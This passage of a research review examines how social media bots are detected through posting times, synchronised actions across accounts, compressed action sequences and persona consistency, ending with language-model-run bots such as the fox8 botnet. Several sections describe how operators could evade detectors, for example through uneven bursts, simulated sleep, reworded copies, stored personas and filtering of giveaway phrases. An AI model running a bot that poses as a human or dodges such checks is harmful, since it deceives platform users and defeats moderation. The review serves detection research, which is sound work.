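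Entropy alone classified 82.8% of the accounts correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. The next best single feature, the share of posts with web links, reached 74.9%, and all the features together reached 96.0%. The full detector almost never confused a human with a bot. Most of its mistakes involved cyborgs, and it classified 5.1% of them as bots and 3.3% as humans.

These figures probably overstate how well the timing test works. The reviewers counted automatic updates as a sign of a bot, so they labeled some accounts as bots partly because they posted at regular intervals. The reviewers also discarded accounts they couldn't decide on, which are the ones a detector would find hardest to classify.

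### Sleep and the working day

An account that posts around the clock is quick to detect. If software makes 20 posts a day at random times, the chance that none falls between midnight and 6 a.m. is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A person leaves a gap like that nearly every day. An account with one or two posts a day gives a detector much less evidence.

In the Chu data, bots were about equally active on every day of the week and at nearly every hour, with a small dip late at night. Humans posted more on weekdays and in the daytime. But some bot software could already limit posting to certain hours, so an operator could imitate a human's overnight break by entering a start and end time.

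Tavares and Faisal (2013), in *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, tested how well the timing of tweets alone can identify the type of account. They collected 100 personal Twitter accounts, 100 run by staff at large companies, and 100 bots, and kept the 244 whose time zone they knew. Using only the hour of each tweet and the time since the previous one, their program told personal accounts from company ones 84.6% of the time. With bots as a third class, it was right 75.8% of the time. Personal accounts were busiest at 9 p.m., company accounts were busiest between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and bots had scattered peaks, according to a passage quoted in Discover's *statistics catch twitter bots in the act*.

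The human accounts in the Chu study were busiest during office hours, while the personal accounts here peaked in the evening. People who tweet from work evidently keep posting hours closer to those of a company's press office than to those of people who tweet at home. A detector that compares everyone with a single human timetable will therefore misjudge many people, and a bot operator can copy any of several human timetables.

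### Whether an account tires

Pozzana and Ferrara studied whether behaviour changes during a single session, which they defined as a run of tweets without a break of an hour or more. They used Botometer scores to label 19,000 accounts as bots and 290,000 as humans, and left out accounts with scores in between. To compare sessions of similar length, they examined those with 20 to 25 tweets, about 1,500 from bots and 13,000 from humans.

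Over the first 20 tweets, humans retweeted more, replied more and mentioned more people, and the tweets they wrote themselves got shorter. Bots showed no clear trend on any of the four measures. The researchers suggest that people get tired and turn to easier actions, or that they read more posts as they go and so have more to react to. Both explanations may be right. Software that only sends out prepared messages doesn't get tired or read posts.

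The evidence that these trends help detection is weaker. The researchers trained detectors on tweets from about 5,000 spam bots and 3,500 humans, using six features of each tweet and three of its session. In cross-validation, the average ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on the type of detector. They also report an ROC-AUC of up to 0.97 and a 14-point gain from adding the session features, but they measured both on a test set that included the training data. One of the three session features was the session's ID number, which doesn't describe behaviour but could help a detector recognise a session it had seen in training.

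The trends also come from sessions of 20 to 25 tweets, which made up only about 0.5% of all sessions in the election data. A bot that posts two or three messages at a time leaves no long session for a detector to examine. An operator could also have a bot shorten its posts and reply more as a session goes on, without posting less. Pozzana and Ferrara suggest that such patterns may be harder for bots to replicate, but they did not test a bot programmed to imitate them.

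### What a human schedule costs the operator

An operator can try to evade any timing test by changing the bot's schedule. Chu and colleagues accept that a bot could copy human timing, but say it would do so "at the cost of much reduced tweeting frequency". They did not measure this reduction, and they describe only two other features as "very hard" to evade, the type of device that sends the posts and the share of posts with links.

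A bot's operator can hide regular timing without posting less, since the bot can publish the same 96 posts a day in uneven bursts instead of at exact intervals. Imitating sleep does reduce output. A bot that posts every 10 minutes makes 144 posts in 24 hours but 96 in 16 hours, a third fewer. The loss in readers is probably smaller, because many of them are asleep too.

Posting at a human pace is the expensive part of looking human, because sending the same number of messages takes more accounts. If 50 posts a day is the most that looks human, an operator with 1,000 messages to send each day needs 20 accounts. At the 2015 asking prices, 20 new Twitter accounts would have cost $1.80, and 20 four-year-old ones would have cost $20.

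The need to keep up a human rhythm for months is a weak defense of timing signals. It would burden a person, but software needs no more supervision on day 200 than on day two. The months hurt the operator only by producing the long record described above, in which small flaws become visible, and by delaying the account's work if it has to look established first.

One Twitter experiment comes closest to measuring how many followers and how much engagement a bot loses by being less active. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues, 2014) describes 120 harmless test bots that ran for 30 days. All of them paused at night, and half were about twice as active as the others. The busier bots gained significantly more followers, replies and retweets. Across three groups of target users, activity level explained between 49% and 73% of the variation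 in follower numbers, more than the bot's apparent gender or the way it produced its text.

A bot that slows down therefore does lose followers, but the experiment doesn't show how many. It gives a percentage of variation, which shows only how much activity mattered compared with the other things the researchers varied. "Activity" covered following people as well as posting, so some of the gain probably came from people who followed back. Every bot slept at night, so the experiment also can't show how many followers a bot loses by sleeping. Freitas and colleagues found it somewhat comforting that a bot had to be active almost every hour to succeed quickly, since platforms could then concentrate on accounts that are regularly active. An operator who can wait a year for an audience would escape that kind of monitoring.

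Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots. Most were among the last the team created, and the researchers suspect Twitter had noticed many registrations from the same internet addresses. If so, Twitter detected more of the bots from how they were registered than from when they posted.

### Schedulers, newsrooms and shift workers

Timing tests detect automation, which many honest accounts use. Chu and colleagues' detector classified 10.5% of more than 500,000 Twitter accounts as bots and 36.2% as cyborgs. Many cyborgs belonged to companies and websites whose software posted every new article while employees answered customers. A platform that punished regularly timed posts would affect these accounts first.

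Among the 2,000 accounts that reviewers had labelled human, the detector classified 1.4% as cyborgs. Chu and colleagues attribute some of these errors to gaps between posts that were slightly too regular and others to wording that resembled spam. Such errors matter little if the platform only adds a label or asks for a further check, but a lot if it suspends accounts automatically.

*Bot or Not?* (Radziwill and Benton, 2016) is a small study that shows how such mistakes arise. It plots each tweet from 21 accounts by the gap before it and the gap after it. The plots for known bots showed horizontal and vertical bands, caused by bursts that followed or preceded long silences. The plot for a friend of the researchers who scheduled her tweets showed the same bands to a lesser degree. The researchers also judged the account of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, to be a bot, mainly because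 it tweeted so often and in a different pattern from two rivals. They did not check who or what was posting. The plot for a bot that imitated a teenage girl, however, looked the same as those of two real teenage girls. Radziwill and Benton sorted the accounts by eye and already knew what most of them were, so the study does not measure how common such mistakes are.

Shift workers are a likely source of false alarms, but none of these studies reports an error rate for them. A detector that treats posts between midnight and 6 a.m. as suspicious will tend to misjudge a nurse who works nights. A detector that checks for a long daily break at any hour would handle her better, unless her shifts rotate and the break keeps moving. An account shared by three colleagues in different time zones might have no break at all. Comparing each account with its own past, as COMPA does for hijacked accounts,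 avoids some of these errors, but it can't identify a bot that has kept the same schedule since its first day.

### Accounts that run on language models

Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026 and describes itself as only for AI agents, offers a large sample of accounts that run on language models. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to read the forum and decide what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied when the agents posted. Many run on OpenClaw, software that activates an agent at a set interval, typically every four hours or more, to check the forum and perhaps post. Li reasons that an agent should post at even intervals without human prompting, and that a human who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals uneven.

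Li measures how evenly an account posts with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Four gaps of 4 hours give 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.2, which gives 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li interprets as human influence. The regular agents posted more often, with a median of 11.3 posts a day against 5.0.

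*Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular gaps between actions in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of its data collection. But their median gaps were all under four minutes, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person could do that, so these accounts were automated despite their irregular timing. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Li left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, while *Form Without Function* counted them, but irregular gaps alone evidently don't prove that a person is typing.

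Li's regular group is doubtful too. Five posts have only four gaps, which can look even by luck. An account that made five posts at random times would score below 0.5 about 13% to 20% of the time, depending on the version of the standard deviation used. Agents near the minimum number of posts would often be misclassified this way, but those with many posts rarely would be. Li also found that extending the observation period from 10 to 14 days lowered the regular share by 4.7 percentage points, as agents that had looked regular turned out not to be.

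The main check on Li's method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards were irregular, and takes this as confirmation that humans had to bring their agents back. Li also explains a rise in regular agents over the following days by saying that they needed no manual reconfiguration and returned before the human operators. Both patterns may be real, but the explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak support for the classification. The regular and irregular groups also did not differ significantly in promotional wording or in their owners' profiles.

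Speed was a clearer sign of automation than regularity. One Moltbook account wrote 8,337 comments in about 10 hours, with a median gap of 2.2 seconds. But accounts on Moltbook did not have to pass for human, and an operator on X or Facebook would slow an account down to hide the automation. Neither study covers language-model accounts that pose as people on such platforms.

Language models may also make it easier for bots to post at human-looking times, because they can hold a conversation. In Radziwill and Benton's sample, one of the bots with the most human-looking timing was a simple program that altered pictures people sent it. It posted in response to their requests, so its posts followed their daily rhythm without any attempt at disguise. A bot that mostly answers people would also follow their rhythm, although it would still have to wait a plausible time before each reply and leave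 some messages unanswered until morning.

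## Repeated sequences and synchronised actions across accounts

*Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes how, in 2014, a losing candidate for mayor of Rome hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts for the campaign. Each account had a stolen photo, a biography, a location and thousands of followers, most of them genuine users. Each posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations from famous people, and dozens of real people tried to start conversations with the bots. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted the message within a few minutes.

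People typically retweet a post one to ten minutes after it appears, according to *RTbust* (Mazza, Cresci and colleagues, 2019), so a quick retweet isn't suspicious in itself. The Rome accounts stood out because the same thousand retweeted quickly every time. An operator can make one account look human by copying a plausible routine, but to make a thousand look human, the operator must also vary their routines, because people's routines differ. Detectors can exploit this by comparing accounts with each other, as Stamper does with join dates.

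### Writing behaviour as a string of letters

Cresci and colleagues compare accounts by the order of their actions, which they encode as "digital DNA":

1. Write one letter for each action, oldest first: A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet.
2. For every number of accounts k, from two up to the whole group, find the longest unbroken run of letters that at least k accounts share.
3. Plot the length of that run against k.
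4. Find the steepest drop in the curve. Label the accounts to its left, which share long runs, as bots and the rest as human.

For example, three accounts might have the sequences TTACTA, CTTACT and ATTACC. The first two share TTACT (five letters), but all three share only TTAC (four letters), so the curve is 5 at k = 2 and 4 at k = 3. The curve can never rise as k increases, because any run that three accounts share is also shared by two of them.

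Real sequences are much longer, and some overlap happens by chance. If two accounts each made 2,000 actions, choosing at random among the three types, their longest shared run would be about 14 letters (2 × log₃ 2,000). A shared run of several hundred letters needs another explanation, such as the accounts using the same software or doing nearly the same thing all day.

In the human sample, the shared run shrank quickly as k grew, while in the bot groups it stayed long until k was close to the size of the group. In a mixture of bots and humans, its length stays high and fairly constant as k grows, then drops sharply, which is why step 4 looks for a drop. Cresci and colleagues also built a version that uses accounts with known labels to learn where to cut.

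The method ignores when actions happen, so bots that carried out the same sequence on different days would still have matching strings. It also ignores which posts an account retweets, so two accounts that each retweet 500 posts in a row share a run of 500 letters even if they have no post in common.

### Results against other detectors

The researchers mixed the 991 accounts they had confirmed as Rome bots with about as many human accounts. They did the same with 464 bots that advertised products sold on Amazon among harmless tweets. The human accounts belonged to people who had answered a question the researchers sent them on Twitter.

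Cresci and colleagues compared Social Fingerprinting with three other detectors. The 2013 detector of Yang, Harkreader and Gu classifies accounts one at a time, using many of the features that the three researchers had ranked by robustness. The other two detectors group similar accounts. Miller and colleagues' detector uses 126 features, 95 of them about the text of tweets, and Ahmed and Abulaish's uses seven, about retweets, hashtags, mentions and links.

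| Detector | Rome bots found | Humans wrongly flagged | Amazon bots found | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Fingerprinting, without labels | 97% | 1.9% | 86% | 0% |
| Social Fingerprinting, trained on labels | 97% | 1.9% | 96% | 2.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 17% | 13.9% | 41% | 15.2% |
| Miller and colleagues | 36% | 30.3% | 31% | 34.6% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish | 94% | 5.7% | 93% | 8.8% |

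Yang and colleagues' detector flagged Rome bots hardly more often than it flagged humans. This is fair evidence that bots had changed too much for it to detect reliably, although it was trained on older spammers and might have done better with newer examples.

Ahmed and Abulaish's seven features scored within a few points of Social Fingerprinting on the Rome bots, so much of the success seems to come from comparing accounts on the right behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is coded as letters. Miller and colleagues also grouped accounts but got poor results, probably because the bots' text was mostly quotations and retweets that people had written.

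In both tests, about half the accounts were bots. That is realistic for a single campaign, since half the accounts that retweeted the Rome candidate were bots. When the researchers reduced the share of bots to between 1% and 10% of 5,000 accounts, the method performed worse the rarer the bots were.

The choice of human accounts may also have made the method look more accurate than it is. People who answer a stranger's question probably reply more than average, so the sample would underrepresent people who only retweet, who are more likely to look like bots.

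### CopyCatch: the same pages at the same times

Facebook's CopyCatch also uses the time and target of each action to look for bought or otherwise dishonest "likes" on Facebook pages. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2019) describes the underground market behind many of these likes, in which services inflate a page's likes for a fee.

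Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, reason that Facebook makes it hard to control many accounts, so an operator has to use the same few for many pages. Their detector takes in only who liked which page and when. It flags a group if

- at least n accounts liked the same m pages, and
- for each of those pages, all the likes fell within one short window of time.

Each page has its own window, so the group can like one page on Monday and another on Friday. A looser version allows accounts to skip some of the pages. Finding every such group exactly would take far too long on a network of Facebook's size, so the detector uses an approximate search.

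Suppose the records cover 90 days and two likes count as synchronised if they fall on the same day. If people spread their likes evenly, two accounts that liked the same page would have about a 1 in 90 chance of doing so on the same day. The chance of a match on all of five shared pages would be 1 in 90⁵, or about one in 5.9 billion. Real likes bunch together when a page is in the news, so matches are more common than that, but five are still hard to explain by chance.

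When Beutel and colleagues published the method, Facebook was already running it on more than a billion users and billions of likes.

### SynchroTrap: any action, repeated over a week

A user can like a page only once but can log in or upload photos any number of times. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built SynchroTrap to cover both kinds of action. For each action, it uses the account, the time and either the target (such as the Instagram user the account followed) or the internet address the action came from.

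Two actions by different accounts match if they share that detail and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts over a week is

matched actions ÷ all actions by either account, counting each matched pair once

If one account followed 10 people in a week, another followed 12, and 8 of these follows matched, their similarity would be 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. SynchroTrap joins every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Facebook acted only on large clusters, because its security team had found that almost all accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious.

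In August 2013, SynchroTrap uncovered 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked random samples from each of the system's five uses and confirmed at least 99% of the sampled accounts in each. In the three uses where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught.

The team also checked how SybilRank, the random-walk method, ranked the accounts. The two methods largely agreed on accounts that installed rogue apps, 80% of which SybilRank put in the lowest quarter of its ranking. But some accounts that uploaded spam photos ranked near the top. Misses of this kind could not have shown up in SybilRank's trial at Tuenti. Cao and colleagues presume that spammers choose well-connected accounts because photos posted from them reach more friends.

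Many of the accounts were real ones that had been hijacked. Of the reviewed accounts that had installed rogue apps, 28.6% were fake, while operators had taken over 42.9% through malware and 21.4% by tricking their owners. These percentages match 4, 6 and 3 out of 14, so the review may have covered very few accounts. Hijacked accounts have real friends and real histories, but SynchroTrap could find them because it didn't rely on either. It detects common control, and some of the accounts it flags are used by a real person most of the time.

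### RTbust: the rhythm of retweets

Outside researchers can't see accounts' internet addresses, but they could once collect the times of tweets. RTbust uses only the times of each retweet and its original tweet. A neural network condenses each account's record into eight numbers, and a clustering program looks for groups of more than ten accounts whose numbers are nearly alike. Mazza and colleagues label every account in such a group as a bot and every other account as human, reasoning that people's behaviour is too varied to cluster.

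The RTbust study collected all ten million Italian retweets from two weeks in June 2018. It kept 63,762 accounts that retweeted between two and 50 times a day, which excluded openly automated accounts, and labelled about 1,000 of them by hand. Among the labelled accounts, RTbust detected 81% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Botometer detected only 31% of the bots.

Social Fingerprinting found 90% of the bots, more than RTbust did, but only 66% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Since slightly more than half of the labelled accounts were bots, this implies that it wrongly flagged nearly half of the humans, while RTbust wrongly flagged about 6%. In its own tests, Social Fingerprinting had wrongly flagged only about 2%. It probably did worse here because all the humans in this dataset retweeted often, and frequent retweeters share long runs of the letter T whether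 they are bots or humans.

RTbust also found two groups that nobody had labelled. One had 44 accounts that retweeted almost nothing except two car brands and a motoring site. The other had almost 300 accounts that promoted an Italian pop singer. The car accounts retweeted the same tweets at different moments, so a detector that only flagged accounts acting within the same few minutes might have missed them.

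### Why hiding a group may be expensive

Several of these teams argue that hiding a group would defeat the operator's purpose, because the accounts' shared task produces patterns that can be detected. If the Rome bots had stopped retweeting the candidate together, they would have served no purpose.

Cao and colleagues add that operators have a limited number of machines and rent some by the hour, so they tend to run many accounts from the same places at the same times. Operators also have to meet customers' deadlines, such as a given number of likes within a set number of days.

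The argument is strong for a campaign that depends on speed, such as pushing a topic up the trending list. It is weaker for someone who sells followers and has a month to deliver them, because they lose little by spreading out the work. The accounts would still have followed the same customers, though, and a detector could check for that overlap without timing data.

An operator who wants to hide that its accounts follow the same customers needs more accounts. Suppose ten customers each want 1,000 followers. An operator with 1,000 accounts has to use every account for every customer. With 10,000 accounts, each needs to follow only one customer, and no two accounts have more than one customer in common. At the 2015 asking price of $0.09 for a new Twitter account, this would raise the cost from $90 to $900, which matters to a business that sells followers for a few cents each.

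Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on evasion. However many accounts an operator owns, only a finite number can act on one target during a week without some pair overlapping too much. With one-hour windows, their upper limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to restrict any operator. The true limit may be far lower, but calculating it is an open mathematical problem.

SynchroTrap's deployment is better evidence. In the first 11 weeks, the number of accounts it caught each week stayed fairly steady for logins, photo uploads and app installations. For page likes and Instagram follows, the number fell after the first month and then levelled off at around 100,000. The researchers suspect that operators had run out of accounts or were lying low. Some operators may instead have learned to evade the detector, but many others evidently kept acting together for weeks after Facebook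 began to catch them.

### Bots that simulate a human crowd

To test how well digital DNA resists disguise, Cresci and colleagues in 2017 shuffled the order of each bot's actions 1,000 times and redrew the curves. The shared runs became shorter, but the curves still clearly differed from the human one because most of a bot's actions were of a single type. Two accounts whose actions are 90% retweets, with the rest split equally between the other types, share a run of about 74 letters even in random order, compared with 14 for two accounts with an even mix.

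*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) used a computer simulation to alter the accounts' sequences until the group's curve resembled that of real people, then mixed the simulated bots with humans and ran existing detectors on the mixture. Social Fingerprinting's F1 score fell from 0.923 to 0.298. The detector missed 79% of the simulated bots and wrongly flagged 20% of the humans, so it did no better than chance.

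Ahmed and Abulaish's detector also fell to chance level, classifying 49.5% of accounts correctly. Miller and colleagues' detector scored 0.480, slightly above its 0.435 on real bots, so its low score is weak evidence that the disguise worked. A companion paper, *On the capability of evolved spambots to evade detection via genetic engineering* by Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, reports that some variants produced with different simulation settings escaped Social Fingerprinting.

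This is a serious result for any signal based only on the order of action types, because an operator controls that order completely and, as with the gaps between posts, can change it without posting less. But the simulated accounts were only strings of letters, with no text, targets or times. The experiment as reported did not require them to retweet a candidate or serve a customer, so it did not test the argument about shared jobs. If the Rome bots had disguised their sequences in this way, they would still have retweeted the same politician within the same few minutes, and a detector like SynchroTrap could have matched those actions.

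The researchers also found that the simulated bots resembled people as a group, but individually were more erratic than a typical person. They measured the entropy of each account's actions as a share of its maximum, so that 1 means an equal mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Real people averaged 0.8, which corresponds to about 65% tweets, 20% replies and 15% retweets. The simulated bots averaged about 1.

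Cresci and colleagues recommend that detectors check for regularity within each account as well as similarity between accounts. The Rome and Amazon bots had the opposite flaw, repeating one action too often, so the regularity check needs both an upper and a lower limit, like the check on gaps between posts. The team did not build the improved detector or test whether a new simulation could pass both the regularity and similarity checks. More broadly, they propose that defenders should simulate the next generation of bots before operators produce it, instead of waiting to collect examples.

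### How long coordinated groups last

A group of accounts may outlast its members because operators replace suspended accounts. For example, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, a 2025 study, found accounts nearly identical in character to a set it had observed in August, but twice as many. Accounts in one cluster posted identical material for a political candidate within five minutes of each other. In another cluster, 21 of 68 accounts still had automatically generated usernames.

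Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) reported much larger numbers in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*. They studied accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese but had posts that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They classed a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They classed an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

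By this rule, 734,173 of 1.07 million accounts were coordinated. Coordinated posts made up 96% of the whole population's output, or 495 million posts. Most of the content was not political.

When the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. The check alone doesn't show how long the accounts stayed active, but they had published an average of up to about 675 coordinated posts each. The business evidently stayed profitable for at least 23 months despite suspensions on this scale.

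These accounts did not have to act at the same time, since the rule matches a text whenever it appears. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) notes more generally that similar actions in a short window and the same actions repeated over a long period can both indicate a concerted effort. A long record helps detect the repeated actions, as it helps detect small flaws in timing.

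The most common text among the Chinese-language posts appeared 65.6 million times. Only 2,327 of those posts matched exactly until the researchers removed emoji, links, usernames and spaces, so the disguise was superficial. A language model could reword every copy, although patterns in its phrasing may then link the accounts.

### Fans, activists and other people who act together

People also coordinate openly. A fan club may agree to post a hashtag at 8 p.m. on a singer's birthday, and an activist group may give its supporters a text to paste. Both produce identical words at the same moment without bots.

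RTbust describes a group of 300 accounts that retweeted almost nobody except the singer Valerio Scanu and an account called ArmataScanu, or "Scanu army". Mazza and colleagues call them a botnet because of their profiles and because their retweets formed patterns that look automated. But the researchers couldn't see who controlled the accounts, and some could have belonged to real fans who used retweeting software.

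When Ichikawa and colleagues applied their rule to one month of posts by Japanese-language accounts, it marked 10.7% of the accounts as coordinated, compared with 63.0% of the Chinese-language accounts. The Japanese figure may include real spam networks, but it may also include people who post the same greeting every morning or let a game post their scores. Nobody checked these accounts by hand, so the figure isn't a false positive rate.

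Requiring accounts to act together repeatedly avoids flagging many innocent groups. SynchroTrap compares a whole week of actions, so a fan club that acts together on one evening would rarely reach a high similarity. Fans who promote the same singer every day might reach it.

Internet addresses can help here, because fans post from their own homes and phones. Cao and colleagues describe 450 accounts advertising diet pills that uploaded photos for a week from a small set of addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts used many. But an address alone is weak evidence. On Facebook, more than 100,000 people a day shared some of the busiest addresses, and the two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught had used about 1.2 million addresses.

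Facebook's samples imply that about 1% of the 730,000 accounts that SynchroTrap caught liking pages were innocent, or roughly 7,300 in one month. Facebook limited the harm by asking accounts in the flagged groups to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software, and by cancelling only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the group. Some abusive accounts also passed the CAPTCHA, and 5% to 15% of the accounts in each use of SynchroTrap were caught twice.

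## What accounts post over time and the effect of language models

Most detectors that compare accounts with one another ignore what the accounts write. Outside researchers can collect posts more easily than internet addresses, but operators control posts more completely than any other part of an account, which is why the 2011 ranking rated every content feature low. That ranking used simple ratios and counts, which an operator can make look normal by adding filler posts. Other properties of an account's writing appear only in a long record and might be harder to fake.

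### What one post shows and what takes many

Measuring a post's length, word choice, links, hashtags and mentions used to help identify bots, because spam is full of links. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users. Links were about seven times as common in the human messages as in the generated ones (4.2% against 0.6%). A detector that looks for too many links would miss these imitations, although an operator who wants clicks still has to post links somewhere.

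Repetition is the simplest long-term property to measure. A compression program such as zip stores repeated sequences only once, so the compressed size shows how repetitive a record is. *TRACE-Bot* applies this to an account's actions, using one letter for original posts, another for retweets and a third for replies. Two hundred retweets in a row shrink from 200 bytes to about 12, while a random sequence of 200 of the three letters cannot shrink below about 40. The same test works on the text of the posts.

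To measure writing style, a program turns each post into numbers, such as sentence length and punctuation habits, and checks how much the posts differ from the account's average. Elmas and colleagues used this kind of comparison to search for repurposed accounts.

To track an account's interests, a program sorts its posts by topic and compares each topic's share from month to month, for example with the symmetric KL divergence that Stamper applies to join dates. For an account that goes from 60% football and 40% cooking to 10% football and 90% cooking, the divergence is (0.6 − 0.1) × ln(0.6/0.1) + (0.4 − 0.9) × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 1.3, where 0 means no change. People's interests also change, so a detector has to learn how much change is normal.

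An account's life story is the hardest thing to check, because a program would have to extract claims about age, job, home town or children and look for pairs that conflict. Ten claims make 45 pairs and 40 claims make 780, so the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the number of claims. If a bot invented each claim afresh and one pair in 200 conflicted, ten claims would produce 0.2 contradictions on average and 40 claims about four. But people also contradict themselves when they joke, lie or move house, and none of the detectors described below tests for contradictions as a separate signal.

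### Why consistency might be hard to sustain

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examines campaigns that pay people to pose as a grassroots movement. It argues that because the people running the accounts do not care about the cause, many spend little time creating distinctive personas or varying their behaviour between accounts, and their employers have limited means to make them try harder. The study found very similar patterns of coordination in campaigns across several continents.

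*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points out that a language model has no continuous memory and responds only to the text it receives at that moment. A bot that uses one may therefore contradict its earlier posts, for example by mentioning two daughters in March and saying in June that it has no children.

An operator can keep a bot's posts largely consistent over time by storing a short description of its character and a summary of what the account has already written, then adding both to the model's input before each post. Researchers who simulate social media users work this way. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) gives each simulated user a detailed role profile at the start of every session and treats restored memory as necessary for realistic behaviour over time.

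A bot could check each new post against everything it had written in the past year with little computation. An account that posts five times a day, at the 156 characters of an average human message in Trokhymovych and colleagues' data, writes about 285,000 characters a year, or roughly 70,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Many current models can take in more than that at once.

### How far model personas drift

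How well the stored persona works depends on how faithfully a model sticks to it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. Another model rated how well the replies matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether they stayed in character. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further when the user asked for practical help, such as a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. Each model's answers to personality questions also moved towards those it gave without a role. These changes occurred even though the dialogues were well within the length the models could process.

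*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which drift appeared within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the original instruction makes up less and less of the text the model attends to.

A social media account, however, is mostly a series of separate posts. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured both situations. Seven models played people with strong, moderate or weak signs of ADHD. The researchers scored them on a 36-point clinical scale, using the models' own questionnaire answers and ratings from models that read the text without knowing the role.

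Across 3,473 fresh conversations, the assigned role explained about 90% of the variation in scores. Repeated runs of the same role with the same model and prompt differed little. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated because the roles ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and subtler roles would have been harder to tell apart. Within single 18-turn conversations, the models' self-descriptions hardly changed, but the observers' ratings of the strongest role fell by 3.5 points. The decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

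A bot detector can only observe an account. *SPASM* (2026) measures consistency by asking a model the same fixed questions before every turn and comparing the answers with the first ones. Nobody can do that to an account on X, so the more reassuring results from questionnaires do not apply to bot detection.

An agent that can rewrite its own persona could drift more. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated world with scarce water, each with a fixed original profile and an editable current one. In three runs of 40 steps, the number of agents that changed their profiles was five, two and one. This is weak evidence of stability, because the runs were short and used one small model, and 8 to 15 agents in each run died early of thirst or in fights. An operator can also avoid this kind of drift by not letting the bot edit its profile.

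Training also helps models simulate a person more consistently over time. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and tested how well a classifier could tell which participant was speaking. The classifier's accuracy shifted between early and late turns by 0.128 on average for models that had only a written description of the person, and by 0.080 for models trained further on such meetings.

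Together these experiments suggest that a bot writing separate posts from a stored persona would stay in character quite well and slip mainly in long exchanges. None of them ran an account for months on a real platform. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that personas drift towards the same average identity, so one operator's characters could come to sound alike, which might help detectors. Nobody appears to have tested this on a botnet.

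### The fox8 botnet

The first well-documented botnet that seemed to run on ChatGPT was discovered through tweets it had posted by mistake. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets with the phrase, posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts were probably not bots, since 76 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

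Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of them. The researchers named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites. Its accounts posted about cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies, and followed, replied to and retweeted each other.

Most of the accounts were more than seven years old but had only about 150 tweets on average. Their age would have made them look human. The operator may have bought or hijacked dormant accounts, which would explain why such old accounts had so few posts, but the study did not establish where they came from. Botometer detected almost none of them at its usual threshold of 2.5.

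The giveaway tweets were rare, so a detector was more likely to find one in a long record than in a short one. The bots' collected timelines contained 1,205 of them, a little over one per account and about 0.8% of all their tweets. If the mistakes fell evenly, a detector would have had about an 8% chance of finding one in ten tweets from an account and a 65% chance in 130. Yang and Menczer expected operators to filter out such phrases, which takes very little effort, but some still do not. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined leaked prompt instructions and repeated text to reconstruct how an influence campaign generated its material.

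The researchers also tried two detectors of machine-written text. GPTZero gave almost every tweet a score near zero, including those in which the bots called themselves language models. A classifier OpenAI offered at the time did better when the researchers scored each tweet and averaged the results for each account. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. With the best threshold, the F1 score was 0.84 on 1,140 bots and 1,140 humans.

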